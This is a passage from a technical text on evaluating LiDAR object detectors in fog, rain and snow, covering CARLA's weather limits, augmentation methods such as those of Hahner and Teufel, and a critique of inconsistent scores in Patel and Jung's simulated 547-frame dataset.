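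*iPad* (2025), a paper on a driving network, compares 20 saved versions of the network and finds that offline collision measures correlated negatively with driving results. The paper suggests this may be because real road users react to the vehicle, while those in the offline test do not. Detector scores may have a similar problem. If a vehicle brakes late because the detector missed an object, all later frames differ from the recording, and a score computed on the recording cannot include them.

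### Measures for the overtaking example

AP is still reasonable for screening. It requires no planner and no assumptions about speed or braking, and anyone with the same annotations can recalculate it. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to compute one detector's offline scores and three days to run its driving test. If a tester adds fog to otherwise identical scenes and keeps the matching rules fixed, a fall in AP means the fog impairs the detector. An AP₄₀ of 0.9 also means the detector can reach a recall of at least 0.9 on those data at some threshold, though perhaps with many false detections.

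The safety analysis needs a measure for each hazardous behaviour. The table lists a suggested measure for each row of the earlier analysis of the car, the cyclist and the truck.

| Hazardous behaviour | Measure | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Holds 60 km/h behind the cyclist | Recall for cyclists within 27 m, and the longest run of misses | Reaction within 1 s; braking at 4 m/s² on a wet road |
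| Passes too close to the cyclist | Signed sideways error of the box's near edge | True outline known to within a few centimetres |
| Pulls out in front of the truck | Distance at which the truck first has a box in four consecutive frames; it must be well over 130 m | Truck keeps to 70 km/h; car pulls out 20 m behind the cyclist and returns 20 m ahead |
| Brakes hard with traffic behind | False boxes in the car's own lane per hour, counting only those that last long enough to trigger braking | A known rule for when the planner brakes |

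The tester calculates all four measures at the confidence threshold the vehicle will use, separately for each level of rain and fog. The ground truth has to extend beyond 130 metres, and the annotations in KITTI and nuScenes don't reach far enough for the truck measure. A simulator can export boxes at any distance and in any fog, but the resulting scores are useful only if its point clouds resemble those of a real sensor.

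## Producing simulated bad-weather point clouds

To measure how early a detector finds the oncoming truck, a tester needs fog, a truck at 70 km/h and a car that pulls out in front of it. This is too dangerous to stage on a public road, but a simulator can run it safely and repeat it with only the fog changed. Testers also don't have to wait for fog to form. Smith and colleagues recorded visibility below 1,000 metres only about 1.2% of the time during two years of continuous measurement at Cardington. The 576 cyclist cases in the test plan, at ten seconds each, would take 96 minutes of simulated driving.

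Since only the fog changes, a tester can also compare the clear and foggy versions of each frame and list every car that the detector finds only in the clear one.

Methods for producing the point clouds differ most in how the tester sets the weather and where the bounding boxes come from.

| Method | Input | Control of the weather | Labels | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulator | Virtual roads, scripted traffic, sensor settings | Depends on the LiDAR model; sometimes none | Exact | Building realistic scenes |
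| Simulator with a physical weather model | The same, plus rain rate or water depth | Physical units | Exact | Modelling and computing time |
| Weather augmentation | Labelled clear-weather scans | Mostly physical units | Drawn by annotators in clear air | A calculation for each point |
| Corruption benchmark | Labelled clear-weather scans | A few fixed grades | Drawn by annotators in clear air | Little beyond running the detector |
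| Learned generator | Many real scans, some in bad weather | Often only a category, such as "heavy rain" | None, unless it alters a labelled scan | Training data and training |

### CARLA's weather settings and its LiDAR

CARLA produces a LiDAR frame by ray casting. It follows each beam in a straight line from the sensor and records a point where the line first hits a surface. The exported bounding boxes include those of cars completely hidden behind a building, so the tester needs a rule for which boxes count towards recall, such as a minimum number of points per box.

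CARLA also has weather settings for rain, fog and puddles, but they change only the camera images. CARLA's *1st. World and client*, a manual page for version 0.9.8, states that weather changes "do not affect physics" and are visuals for the camera sensors. A later 0.9 edition of the page repeats the note. The documentation of Scenic, a tool for describing test scenes, quotes CARLA's reference text as saying that cloudiness and precipitation affect only the colour camera.

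The newer version, built on Unreal Engine 5, offers 14 weather settings, among them fog density, wetness and dust storms, as CARLA lists them. But the source code in CARLA's *RayCastLidar.cpp*, with a copyright date of 2026, still calculates a point's intensity from only two quantities, the distance *d* and an attenuation rate *a* that belongs to the LiDAR:

*I* = exp(−*a* · *d*).

A tester can check any other version by recording the same scene in clear weather and in maximum fog, with random effects switched off. If the two point clouds are identical, the weather settings don't affect the LiDAR. In the monoDrive simulator, a higher precipitation setting does increase the LiDAR's attenuation, but the setting is on a scale from 0 to 100, not in millimetres per hour.

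To imitate weather in CARLA, the user has to change the LiDAR's own settings. The defaults below come from CARLA's *Sensors reference* for version 0.9.14.

| Setting | Default | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 10 m | Maximum distance of a point |
| Attenuation rate | 0.004 per metre | Lowers intensity with distance |
| General drop-off | 0.45 | Share of points removed at random |
| Intensity limit | 0.8 | No further removal above this intensity |
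| Drop-off at zero intensity | 0.4 | Chance of removing a point with no intensity left |
| Range noise | 0 m | Standard deviation of random shifts along the beam |

The latest CARLA *Sensors reference* adds a solid-state LiDAR modelled on the Hesai AT128, with the same defaults for range, attenuation, drop-off and noise.

CARLA's default settings simulate fog poorly. Its formula uses the one-way distance, so *a* has to be twice the extinction coefficient. For an MOR of 50 metres, *a* is 0.12 per metre, and a surface 50 metres away gets an intensity of exp(−6) = 0.0025. The chance of removal falls linearly from 0.4 at zero intensity to 0 at the limit of 0.8, so CARLA keeps about 60% of the points on this surface that survive the general drop-off. A real LiDAR with a clear-air range of 200 metres would reach only 31 metres in the same fog and record none of these points. Raising the drop-off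 at zero intensity to 1 removes nearly all of them, but it also removes 89% of those at 20 metres, where the real sensor should still detect bright surfaces.

The formula also omits surface reflectivity, so a number plate and a tyre at the same distance get the same intensity. A ray returns a point only where it hits an object, so no setting produces echoes from droplets. Range noise only moves existing points along the beam. Testing PointPillars in "foggy" CARLA scenes with unchanged LiDAR settings therefore tests it in clear air. This matters for the 547-frame CARLA dataset examined in the next section.

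CARLA also freezes the scene while it calculates a measurement, so a simulated full sweep has no motion distortion. During a real sweep of a tenth of a second, a car at 60 km/h moves 1.7 metres, which distorts the point cloud unless software corrects it.

### Rain and spray inside the simulator

Developers can replace CARLA's simple LiDAR with a physics-based model. Some of these models combine the spread of the beam with randomly placed raindrops and run in real time. *Realistic Rainy Weather Simulation for LiDARs in CARLA Simulator* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adds the spray behind other vehicles, which is particularly hard to insert into a recorded scan.

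They model two of the four ways in which a tyre throws up water: the water that the tread carries up and flings off behind, and the wave it pushes out to the side. The chassis and mudflaps quickly stop most of the rest. The volume flung off by the tread per second is

*V* = *K* · *b* · *v* · *h*,

where *K* is the share of the tyre's width taken up by grooves, *b* presumably the tyre's width, *v* the speed and *h* the depth of water in the grooves. With grooves over a quarter of a 20-centimetre tyre, 3.5 millimetres of water in them and a speed of 90 km/h, this comes to 4.4 litres per second, or about 8 million drops one millimetre across. To save computing time, Yang and colleagues move droplets in groups of ten. They delete a droplet when it hits something, after 1.5 seconds in the air, or when it is more than 75 metres from the sensor.

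The depth of water on the road scales with the rain rate to the power of 0.6, so doubling the rain rate makes the water about half again as deep. The tester can therefore control spray through rain rate and speed. Yang and colleagues also randomly vary the amount of water between 0.5 and 1.5 times the calculated value, because real recordings show separate clouds of mist where the road is uneven.

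Intensity was harder to model because CARLA has no data on how reflective its materials are. Yang and colleagues trained a network on real scans from the Waymo Open Dataset to predict intensity from colour, distance, type of object and one of four weather categories. Adding the weather category reduced the typical error over all conditions from 0.087 to 0.085, but in heavy rain the error rose from 0.0685 to 0.0700. With a wider field of view, the error fell slightly in every condition. The real scans had no labels for spray, so they drew the intensity of spray points from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.0025. They give its variance as 0.0004, but this is probably the standard deviation, since a variance that large would make about 45% of the intensities negative.

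The resulting dataset has 10,000 frames of motorway driving at 80 to 100 km/h, in rain of 30 to 60 mm/h. At ten frames per second, that is less than 17 minutes. To test the dataset, Yang and colleagues trained the PointPillars detector on 16,000 sunny Waymo frames plus 1,600 rainy ones, either real or simulated, and scored the detector on real recordings.

| Test data and required IoU | AP with real rainy frames in training | AP with simulated rainy frames in training |
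|---|---|---|
| Rainy, 0.5 | 76.1 | 78.5 |
| Rainy, 0.7 | 38.6 | 36.4 |
| Sunny, 0.5 | 76.5 | 78.7 |
| Sunny, 0.7 | 50.2 | 56.7 |

Yang and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that these validate the authenticity of their data. In rain, the detector trained with simulated frames did better at the looser IoU threshold and worse at the stricter one. The largest difference appeared in sunshine, so it probably has little to do with how well they simulated rain. The comparison also lacks a detector trained only on sunny frames, so it can't show how much either set of rainy frames helped.

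### Adding fog to real scans

Weather augmentation adds simulated weather to a scan of real cars, trees and surfaces. Hahner and colleagues apply the following steps to each point, given its distance *R*₀ and its clear-air intensity *i*.

1. They weaken the object's echo: *i*_hard = *i* · exp(−2*αR*₀).
2. They calculate the echo from the fog. The product *i* · *R*₀² / *β*₀ gives the strength of the pulse, where *β*₀ is an assumed reflectivity. They then add up the light that the droplets between the sensor and the object scatter back. The pulse blurs each echo over about 6 metres, so this sum has no simple formula, and the software evaluates it every 10 centimetres. The highest value is *i*_soft.
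3. They keep the stronger echo. If it is the object's, the point stays where it is, with intensity *i*_hard. If it is the fog's, the point moves along the beam to the peak of the fog echo and gets the intensity *i*_soft. A random factor between 0.5 and 2 then changes its distance, because otherwise all false points would lie on a perfect circle around the sensor.

The next table gives a worked example for an MOR of 50 metres with their settings. The receiver is assumed to cover the beam from one metre in front of the sensor, though manufacturers rarely publish this distance.

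| Distance of the object | Object's echo, as a share of *i* | Fog echo, as a share of *i* | Point in the simulated scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 9.1% | 0.4% | On the object |
| 30 m | 2.7% | 0.9% | On the object |
| 40 m | 0.8% | 1.6% | In the fog, about 2 to 9 m away |
| 50 m | 0.25% | 2.5% | In the fog, about 2 to 9 m away |

The fog echo seems to grow with distance only because *i* is lower for more distant objects. The switch happens at about 36 metres, close to the 31 metres calculated earlier.

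Both echoes are proportional to *i*, and Hahner and colleagues use the same *β*₀ for every point. The intensity therefore cancels out of the comparison, and every surface disappears at the same distance. The simulated car loses its whole outline at once, so the algorithm doesn't produce the partial shapes seen in the Cerema chamber.

The algorithm also never deletes a point, although a real sensor records nothing when both echoes are too weak. And it can't add a false point to a beam that had no point in the clear scan, for example one aimed at the sky or across an open field. Real fog causes the most false points in those directions. Finally, the algorithm gives the fog the same density everywhere. The underlying equation allows *α* to change along the beam, so a developer could add the fog patches from the test plan, but would have to write the code for them.

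To test the method, Hahner and colleagues trained five detectors on 3,469 clear-weather scenes from the Seeing Through Fog dataset, with and without simulated fog, and scored them on 786 scenes recorded in real dense fog. The table gives AP₄₀ for cars at moderate difficulty, with a required IoU of 0.5. The middle column gives results for an older, simpler fog simulation that came with the dataset.

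| Detector | Clear scans only | Older fog simulation | Fog simulation by Hahner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 46.0 | 46.6 | 47.4 |
| PointRCNN | 45.0 | 47.0 | 48.0 |
| SECOND | 43.0 | 43.6 | 44.0 |
| Part-A² | 38.2 | 41.6 | 42.8 |
| PointPillars | 35.2 | 38.2 | 39.1 |

All five improved, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although no spread across repeated training runs is reported. The gain is small compared with the loss in fog. PointPillars trained on clear scans scored 74.6 in clear weather and 35.2 in dense fog, and training with simulated fog recovered 3.9 of the roughly 39 points lost. Part of that loss may come from different traffic in the two test sets. Performance in clear weather hardly changed. The results for cyclists mean little because the dense-fog set contains only 28 of them.

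For SOTIF, the study supports simulated fog as a partial remedy. It used the simulated scans only for training, so it doesn't show that a score on simulated fog predicts the score on real fog. The older simulation, which models the fog echo only by rule of thumb, already gave PointPillars three of the four points, so a simulation can evidently help in training without being very accurate.

### Rain, snow and wet roads on real scans

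Teufel and colleagues at the University of Tübingen simulate raindrops or snowflakes as randomly placed spheres in front of the sensor and replace each laser beam with a star-shaped bundle of about 100 rays. For rain, the software changes a beam's point if more than 15% of the rays hit drops. If more than 80% of those hits are on a single drop, the software moves the point to that drop, creating a false point. Otherwise, it deletes the point. For snow, the two limits are 60% and 20%.

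The rays are densest in the middle of the star, so a drop at the exact centre with a fifth of the beam's diameter intercepts about a fifth of the rays, although it covers only 4% of the beam's area. That is enough to create a false point. Real laser beams are also brighter in the middle, which may justify some of this extra weight on the centre.

In fog there are too many droplets to trace, so Teufel and colleagues use probabilities instead. The chance that fog changes a point at distance *d* is

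*p* = 1 − exp(−*ε* · *d*),

where *ε* depends on visibility. The software deletes most of the changed points and moves the others towards the sensor. Unlike Hahner and colleagues, they fitted the values to real recordings from the Cerema fog chamber, and they did so twice. One fit minimised the distances between simulated and real points, the other the difference in how points are distributed over distance.

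| Visibility and distance | Points changed, first fit | Points changed, second fit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m, object at 20 m | 95% | 88% |
| 200 m, object at 20 m | 59% | 8% |
| 200 m, object at 50 m | 89% | 18% |

The two fits nearly agree in dense fog, but at a visibility of 200 metres they differ by a factor of almost eight for an object at 20 metres, even though both come from the same recordings. The values for an object at 50 metres are also extrapolated beyond the length of the chamber. A tester who reports a result for "fog with 200 metres of visibility" from this simulation should run both versions and treat the difference as part of the uncertainty.

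Teufel and colleagues then ran PointPillars, trained on clear KITTI scans, on the altered data. Mean AP over cars, cyclists and pedestrians fell by up to 40 percentage points in fog, 32 in rain and 28 in snow. The rain figure looks high, because two of the three sensors in Darmstadt recorded few false points even in the heaviest rain. Teufel and colleagues also based their rain limits on chamber recordings, so the simulation may partly reproduce artificial rain. AP for pedestrians even rose slightly as the rain increased, because the added noise suppressed some false detections while the correct ones remained.

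Other models follow the physics more closely. *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (Kilic, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) covers rain, snow and fog and, according to Yang and colleagues, builds on Mie's theory of how small spheres scatter light. Hahner and colleagues extended their own approach in *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022). They place snowflakes across the plane that each laser sweeps and calculate how much of the beam each flake blocks. They also add a film of water to the ground, which removes points with weak returns from the road. This wet-road model does not cover the spray that tyres throw up.

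### Corruption benchmarks

A team that only wants to compare detectors can use ready-made corrupted datasets. Dong, Kang and colleagues created KITTI-C and nuScenes-C for *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions* (2023) by altering the original test data in more than twenty ways, including rain, snow, fog and strong sunlight, each at five levels of severity. *Robo3D* (2023) uses eight corruptions at three levels of severity, including fog, snow, wet ground and sensor faults such as missing beams. It also calls its datasets KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, so a score on either is ambiguous unless the benchmark is named.

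*Robo3D* summarises the results for each corruption as a resilience rate, which is the average score over the three grades divided by the score on clean data. If a detector has an AP of 0.80 on clean scans and 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40 in light, moderate and heavy fog, its resilience rate is 0.57/0.80 = 0.71. This average does not show that the detector lost half its AP in heavy fog, the grade that matters most for the ODD. A poor detector can also get a high rate because its score on clean data is already low.

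The grades have no common unit. Grade 3 fog and grade 3 snow are not equally severe, frequent or dangerous. A safety analysis can use a grade only after someone has traced it back to a visibility or a rain rate. The rankings published in 2023 are out of date because they cover detectors of that time. The procedure is still useful for screening if a team runs it on its current detector and again on each retrained version.

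### Learned generators

A generative network learns from examples what scans in bad weather look like, without equations for droplets. Diffusion models, now the most common kind, learn to turn random noise into a plausible scan step by step. *WeatherGen* (2025) trains one such model for several kinds of weather, whereas physical simulators usually need a separate model for each.

A network trained to produce bad-weather point clouds could capture effects that no published model describes, such as a manufacturer's signal processing. But it can learn these effects only from real recordings made with that sensor, and dense fog and heavy spray are rare in such recordings. If developers fill the gap with simulated scans, the network also learns the simulation's errors.

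Learned generators also give less control over the weather they simulate. Yang and colleagues had no measured rain rates, so they had to label whole Waymo recordings as clear, wet ground, light rain or heavy rain. A generator trained on such labels can produce "heavy rain" but not a specified rate such as 30 mm/h. If the generator creates a scan from noise, someone has to annotate the result. If it alters a labelled scan, it may move or reshape a car so that the original box no longer fits. It might also add a plausible cluster of points where there was no object, and a tester would then count a reasonable detection as false. Learned generators are therefore better suited to training and finding unexpected weaknesses than to testing at a specified level of fog.

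### The sensor cover, the road and other drivers

Few of these methods include water or dirt on the sensor's cover. A tester can imitate an even film by weakening all echoes by the same factor. If the film lets 80% of the light through, each echo keeps 64% of its strength, because the light crosses the film twice. Simulating individual drops that bend the beam requires an optical model of the cover.

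Weather also changes how vehicles move. CARLA's rain doesn't reduce the tyres' grip, so the simulated car brakes as if on dry asphalt. In the cyclist example, the simulated car would need to detect the cyclist at 20 metres, rather than the 27 metres needed on a wet road. A detector that finds the cyclist only at 23 metres would therefore pass the simulated test but fail on a real wet road. The tester has to reduce the friction separately.

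Drivers slow down in fog, leave different gaps or stay at home. A tester can script this behaviour in a simulator if there are measurements of how people drive in fog. An augmented scan adds fog to a recording made in clear weather, so the traffic and the distances between cars stay as they were that day. The number of points on each car before the fog is added therefore also reflects clear-weather traffic.

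## A simulated 21-weather dataset examined

In a simulation study presented at the 2024 VEHITS conference on vehicle technology, Patel and Jung took detectors trained on real KITTI scans and ran them on CARLA point clouds from 21 weather settings. The resulting scores are not evidence about rain, and some are inconsistent with one another.

### One motorway scene, 547 frames

The automated car drives in lane 3 of a motorway, behind a faster car travelling at 90 km/h. It estimates that car's speed and distance from data received by radio. The faster car then changes lane to overtake a car travelling at 60 km/h, and the automated car has to detect the slower car with its LiDAR and brake.

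Suppose the automated car is also travelling at 90 km/h. With a closing speed of 30 km/h and a one-second reaction time, the earlier braking formula shows that it needs 13 metres on dry asphalt and 17 metres on a wet road. If the car keeps a two-second gap of 50 metres, the slower car is at least 55 metres away when it comes into view. The detector then has more than four seconds to find it, so a few missed frames would do no harm, but a persistent miss could cause a crash.

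The 21 weather settings combine seven CARLA presets (clear, cloudy, wet, wet and cloudy, soft rain, medium rain and hard rain) with three times of day (noon, sunset and night). None includes fog or snow. The simulated LiDAR makes ten sweeps a second, and Patel and Jung saved every fifth one, so the 547 frames cover about four and a half minutes of driving. That is an average of 26 frames, or 13 seconds, per setting. Patel and Jung assigned 492 frames to a test set and 55 to a validation set, but don't state which frames the scores come from. If the scores came from the validation set, they would be based on an average of fewer than three frames per setting.

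All the annotated objects are cars. Patel and Jung chose medium-sized models in light colours so that the LiDAR would detect them well. These include a Dodge Charger, used for both the lead and the following vehicle. Colour makes no difference with CARLA's standard LiDAR, because its intensity formula omits reflectivity, but light paint would make the test easier on a real road.

The dataset uses KITTI's format, so detection software written for KITTI can read it. Each frame has a point cloud, a camera image, a calibration file and a list of bounding boxes. CARLA's coordinate system is left-handed and KITTI's is right-handed, so the export script has to mirror the boxes.

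### The published scores

Patel and Jung used two open-source toolkits that supply trained detectors and the software to score them. They used MMDetection3D to calculate AP for six detectors at a required IoU of 0.7. The table shows their values rounded to one decimal place, and asterisks mark seven values discussed below.

| Detector | AP₁₁ easy | AP₁₁ moderate | AP₁₁ hard | AP₄₀ easy | AP₄₀ moderate | AP₄₀ hard |
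|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-A² | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 | 86.6 | 77.9 | 75.6 |
| PV-RCNN | 89.8 | 88.1 | 87.4 | 89.8 | 82.2* | 79.5* |
| PointPillars | 86.2 | 76.9 | 74.1 | 94.8* | 91.0* | 87.8* |
| MVX-Net | 82.0 | 70.9 | 71.8 | 82.9 | 70.7 | 70.3 |
| Dynamic Voxelization | 89.4 | 87.8 | 85.8 | 93.2 | 80.2* | 70.9* |
| SECOND | 87.0 | 76.9 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 81.4 | 75.4 |

They used the other toolkit, OpenPCDet, to calculate recall for three detectors. The toolkit reports recall both for the regions that the first stage proposes and for the final boxes.

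| Detector | Final boxes, IoU 0.3 | Final boxes, IoU 0.5 | Proposals, IoU 0.3 | Proposals, IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-A² | 0.515 | 0.346 | 0.516 | 0.354 |
| PointRCNN | 0.460 | 0.288 | 0.450 | 0.232 |
| SECOND | 0.516 | 0.369 | 0.515 | 0.369 |

Patel and Jung write that recall stays above 50% at the lower threshold. That is true of Part-A² and SECOND, but PointRCNN reaches only 45% and 46%.

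### No measurement of weather

Each score covers the whole dataset, so neither table shows how rain or time of day affects detection. Nine of the 21 settings include rain. If a detector found 90% of the cars in the other twelve settings and 70% in the rainy ones, its overall recall would be 81%, the same as for a detector that found 81% in every setting.

Separate scores for each weather setting would probably not help either. CARLA's weather changes only the camera images, and Patel and Jung give no noise or attenuation values for the LiDAR. Unless their script changes these values with the weather, the detectors received 21 clear-weather LiDAR recordings. Any difference between settings would then come from the driving, which may have varied because one of the setup's three programs lets a person control the automated car.

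MVX-Net could be an exception, because it combines the point cloud with the camera image, where rain and darkness are visible. But the paper states that the study used no camera images, and it doesn't explain how MVX-Net ran without them.

The dataset also contains only one scene. Frames half a second apart show the same cars from almost the same position, and Patel and Jung (2026) themselves stress that frames from one recorded sequence are not independent. If each setting is one run, it provides only one independent observation, however many frames it contains.

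The easy, moderate and hard columns use the difficulty levels from *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, which do not depend on the weather. A nearby car can be rated easy even in heavy rain at night. Readers could mistake the levels for weather conditions, particularly since Patel and Jung refer to "easy" conditions.

KITTI's filter also makes AP leave out the moment that this scene was designed to test. When the slower car comes into view at 55 metres, it would be about 20 pixels high in KITTI's camera, too small to count at any level. It would begin to count at 43 metres, almost a second and a half later. The easy level also excludes it while the faster car hides part of it. The distance at which a car begins to count depends on the virtual camera's focal length, which the paper doesn't give. At a focal length of 400 pixels, for example, it would be 24 metres.

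### No matching score on real data

To measure how much performance a detector loses on simulated data, a tester would need the same model file's score on real clear-weather scans, calculated with the same software. Patel and Jung don't report that score. The nearest figure comes from their 2026 paper, in which four PointPillars networks, combined by a vote, found 85.8% of all annotated cars in KITTI's validation data at an IoU of 0.5. The three detectors in the CARLA study found 29% to 37% at that IoU.

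The detectors differ, so the gap of about 50 points can't be attributed entirely to the simulated data, but it is large enough to justify checking the labels and the virtual sensor. The size of the cars could also contribute. A Dodge Charger is about 5 metres long and 1.9 metres wide, while PointPillars' template for KITTI cars measures 3.9 by 1.6 metres. If a detector placed a template-sized box entirely inside the true box, with the correct height, the IoU would be 0.66. The detection would count as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. Detectors adjust the template's size, but they learned the adjustment from German cars.

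### Scores that contradict each other

SECOND has an AP₄₀ of 81.4% at the moderate level and an IoU of 0.7, but a recall of only 0.369 at the looser IoU of 0.5. A recall of 0.369 covers 14 of the 40 recall levels, so AP₄₀ could be at most 35%, even with perfect precision. For Part-A², the other detector in both tables, the limit is 32.5%, but the reported AP₄₀ is 77.9%. The two sets of scores must therefore differ in the objects, the detections or the measure of overlap they use.

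The recall and AP₄₀ values may cover different sets of cars. The paper doesn't split recall by difficulty, so the recall values may include every car that the simulator exported, even those far away or hidden behind other vehicles. To reach an AP₄₀ of 81.4%, SECOND must have found at least 82.5% of the cars that count at the moderate level. If it found 36.9% of all exported cars, the cars that count can make up at most 45% of them. More than half of the exported cars would then have to be too small, too hidden or too far outside the image to count. This is plausible for a simulator, but the paper doesn't report how many boxes the frames contain.

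The software may exclude some detections too. According to MMDetection3D's *Source code for mmdet3d.datasets.kitti_dataset*, the toolkit by default discards predicted boxes that are behind the sensor, more than 70.4 metres ahead, or more than 40 metres to either side. A labelled car outside this area counts as missed unless the evaluation also leaves it out.

The overlap measure may also differ. MMDetection3D's documentation describes an evaluation with KITTI's metrics, and KITTI's software calculates AP for boxes in the camera image, boxes seen from above and full 3D boxes. Patel and Jung don't specify which they report, and their formula for IoU uses areas rather than volumes. The choice could matter a great deal if the export contains an error in height. KITTI stores a box's position as the middle of its underside. If the export script wrote the middle of the whole box instead, every ground-truth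 box would be half its height too high. A perfect detection would then have an IoU of 1 from above but only 0.33 in 3D, so it would pass at a threshold of 0.3 and fail at 0.5. An error this large can't be the whole explanation, because the detectors still found about a third of the cars at 0.5.

Finally, the toolkits may have used different versions of SECOND. Patel and Jung describe it as a single-stage detector, yet the recall table has values for two stages. OpenPCDet also has a two-stage version, SECOND-IoU, whose second stage gives the boxes new confidence scores but doesn't move them. That would explain why recall is almost the same before and after the second stage.

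The most likely cause seems to be that the two scores count different cars, because simulators routinely export hidden ones. A tester could settle the question by calculating both scores from the same saved detections by one version of SECOND, first with all the cars and then with only those at the moderate level.

The AP table has a problem of its own. AP₁₁ and AP₄₀ summarise the same curve, so they can differ only slightly. The 40 recall levels form ten groups of four, and the last level in each group is also one of the eleven. Interpolated precision never rises as recall increases, so within a group it stays between its values at two neighbouring levels of the eleven. In per cent, this gives

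1.1 · AP₁₁ − 10 ≤ AP₄₀ ≤ 1.0725 · AP₁₁.

For PointPillars at the moderate level, an AP₁₁ of 76.9 means that AP₄₀ must be between 74.6 and 82.5, but the table gives 91.0. For Dynamic Voxelization at the hard level, AP₄₀ must be at least 84.4, but the table gives 70.9. In seven of the 18 pairs, AP₄₀ is outside the range that AP₁₁ allows, too high in three and too low in four. The two halves of the table may come from different runs or overlap measures, or someone may have copied values into the wrong cells.

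PointPillars ranks first of the six detectors at every difficulty level by AP₄₀, but fourth at the easy and moderate levels and fifth at the hard level by AP₁₁. Neither ranking is a good reason to choose a detector until someone recalculates the values.

### A working pipeline and published data

The study is more useful as engineering. Patel and Jung scripted a driving scene with a potential hazard, synchronised the simulator with the recording program, and exported labelled scans that two standard toolkits could read. Another team could keep most of this pipeline and replace the LiDAR model.

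Patel's *SOTIF PCOD* provides the frames as a 1.84-gigabyte file on IEEE DataPort, along with a small archive of the scenario and export scripts. The record lists it as a "standard dataset", a category that normally requires a subscription. Anyone with access can check the data by comparing the point clouds from clear noon and hard rain, reading the LiDAR settings and counting the cars in the labels.

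Patel and Jung conclude that pretrained detectors can be run on such data, and the study supports this. They also take the score differences between difficulty levels and IoU thresholds as a sign that the detectors need further optimisation to close the gap between simulated and real data. But on real data too, scores usually fall with harder objects and never rise with stricter thresholds. A better score on simulated scans is also not a safety goal in itself, because training on CARLA scans could raise it while making the detector worse on real roads.

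### A test that could show an effect of weather

A redesigned test could keep the motorway scene, but it would need weather that affects the LiDAR data and more than one traffic arrangement. The values below are suggestions.

| Element | Published dataset | Redesigned test |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 21 CARLA presets | Clear air; fog with an MOR of 200, 100 and 50 m; rain of 10 and 30 mm/h, all applied to the point cloud |
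| Traffic | One scene | 20 arrangements with different gaps, speeds and lanes |
| Objects | Light-coloured cars | Light and dark cars, trucks and motorcycles |
| Frames | Every fifth | All |
| Comparison | None | The same arrangement in clear air, and the same model file on real KITTI scans |
| Scores | Pooled over all settings | Recall within 17 m, and the distance at which the slower car first has a box in four consecutive frames, for each weather setting |

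The six weather settings and 20 arrangements make 120 runs. At 13 seconds each, they give 26 minutes of simulated driving and 15,600 frames. The tester can leave out sunset and night because they make no difference to CARLA's LiDAR. Each arrangement has to run identically in every weather setting, which rules out manual driving and requires the same random seed.

A larger CARLA dataset, Adver-City, combines scenes and weather in this way. Queen's University lists 110 scenarios with 24,087 frames, covering five road layouts, eleven combinations of weather and time of day, and two traffic densities. The objects include cars, trucks, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians. Because the dataset comes from CARLA, a tester has to check first whether the weather affects its point clouds. Each weather setting has only ten scenarios, on five layouts.

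For a comparison based on real scans, a tester could use *Adverse Weather Kitti 360*, which adds simulated rain, fog and snow to nine long drives recorded in clear weather. The cars, surfaces and sensor are real, and a mask marks every point that the simulated weather has changed, so the tester can check whether a car that the detector misses only in fog has lost points. The tester can't change the traffic in these recordings, so the CARLA scene is still needed to test how early the detector finds a slower car behind one that changes lane.

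The analysis can be simple because every arrangement appears in every weather setting. For each arrangement, the tester records whether the detector first finds the slower car at a shorter distance in fog than in clear air. If fog had no effect, shorter and longer distances would be equally likely. A shorter distance in 15 of the 20 arrangements would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.04 in a two-sided sign test). With only five arrangements, even a shorter distance in all five would give p = 0.06.

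## Testing on recordings made in real bad weather

A recording made on a foggy road includes much that simulations leave out, such as water on the sensor cover, the manufacturer's signal processing and the way people drive when they cannot see far. But the tester does not control the scene, so the foggy drives may differ from the clear-weather drives in road, time of day and traffic, and any of these differences can change the score.

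### From a drive to a score

To measure how fog affects a detector, a tester needs drives in fog and in clear air with the same LiDAR, sensor settings and model file. Published comparisons often change several of these at once. Yang and Bos criticise an earlier study that merged four datasets recorded with different LiDARs and reported a drop of up to 50% in vehicle detection in heavy snow. The difference in sensors may explain some of that drop. Training data can cause a similar problem. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) tests the PV-RCNN detector on snowy Canadian recordings after training it on different sets of scans, some from the same Canadian dataset and some from elsewhere. Training on the Canadian scans also fits the detector to the test car's LiDAR and the local roads, so if it does better with them, the snow may not be the reason.

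The weather label should be a measurement from the drive itself, such as visibility in metres or rain in mm/h. One value per drive is too coarse, since the rain rate in Darmstadt more than doubled and fell back within 20 seconds. Few public datasets contain such measurements, so researchers use substitutes. *LIORNet* (2026) uses recordings made in ordinary snow, during official snowfall advisories and during heavy-snow warnings, but a warning usually covers a whole region for hours. Yang and Bos count the snow points that a filter finds in each frame. This count follows the weather closely, but it also depends on the LiDAR, and filters mistake some real points for snow.

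The tester then assigns whole drives, not single frames, to training or testing. K-Radar, a Korean dataset described below, has 17,458 training frames and 17,536 test frames, according to *RAF* (2026). Its creators put every condition in both halves. Anyone using this split should check that no drive has frames in both halves.

Detectors should be scored separately for each combination of weather and distance. Suppose a detector finds 95% of cars within 30 metres and 60% of those farther away, whatever the weather. If 80% of the cars in the foggy drives are near, but only 50% in the clear ones, its overall recall is 88% in fog and 77.5% in clear air. The overall figures make fog seem to improve detection, although it has no effect in this example.

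### Public datasets

The *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020), or CADC, contains winter drives around Waterloo, Ontario. In *How Hard is Snow?* (2025), Tang, Sedwards and colleagues extended it to CADC+ by adding clear-weather drives from the same period. For *K-Radar* (2022), Paek, Kong and Wijaya recorded data from LiDAR, cameras and a radar that also measures height. Hahner and colleagues tested their fog simulation on Seeing Through Fog. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) reports that this dataset covers more than 10,000 kilometres of driving. WADS-3D contains Yang and Bos's Michigan recordings.

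| Dataset | LiDAR beams | Place | Conditions | Annotated data | Weather label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WADS-3D (2026) | 64 | Michigan | Snow | 4,100 frames, 30,104 cars | Snow points per frame |
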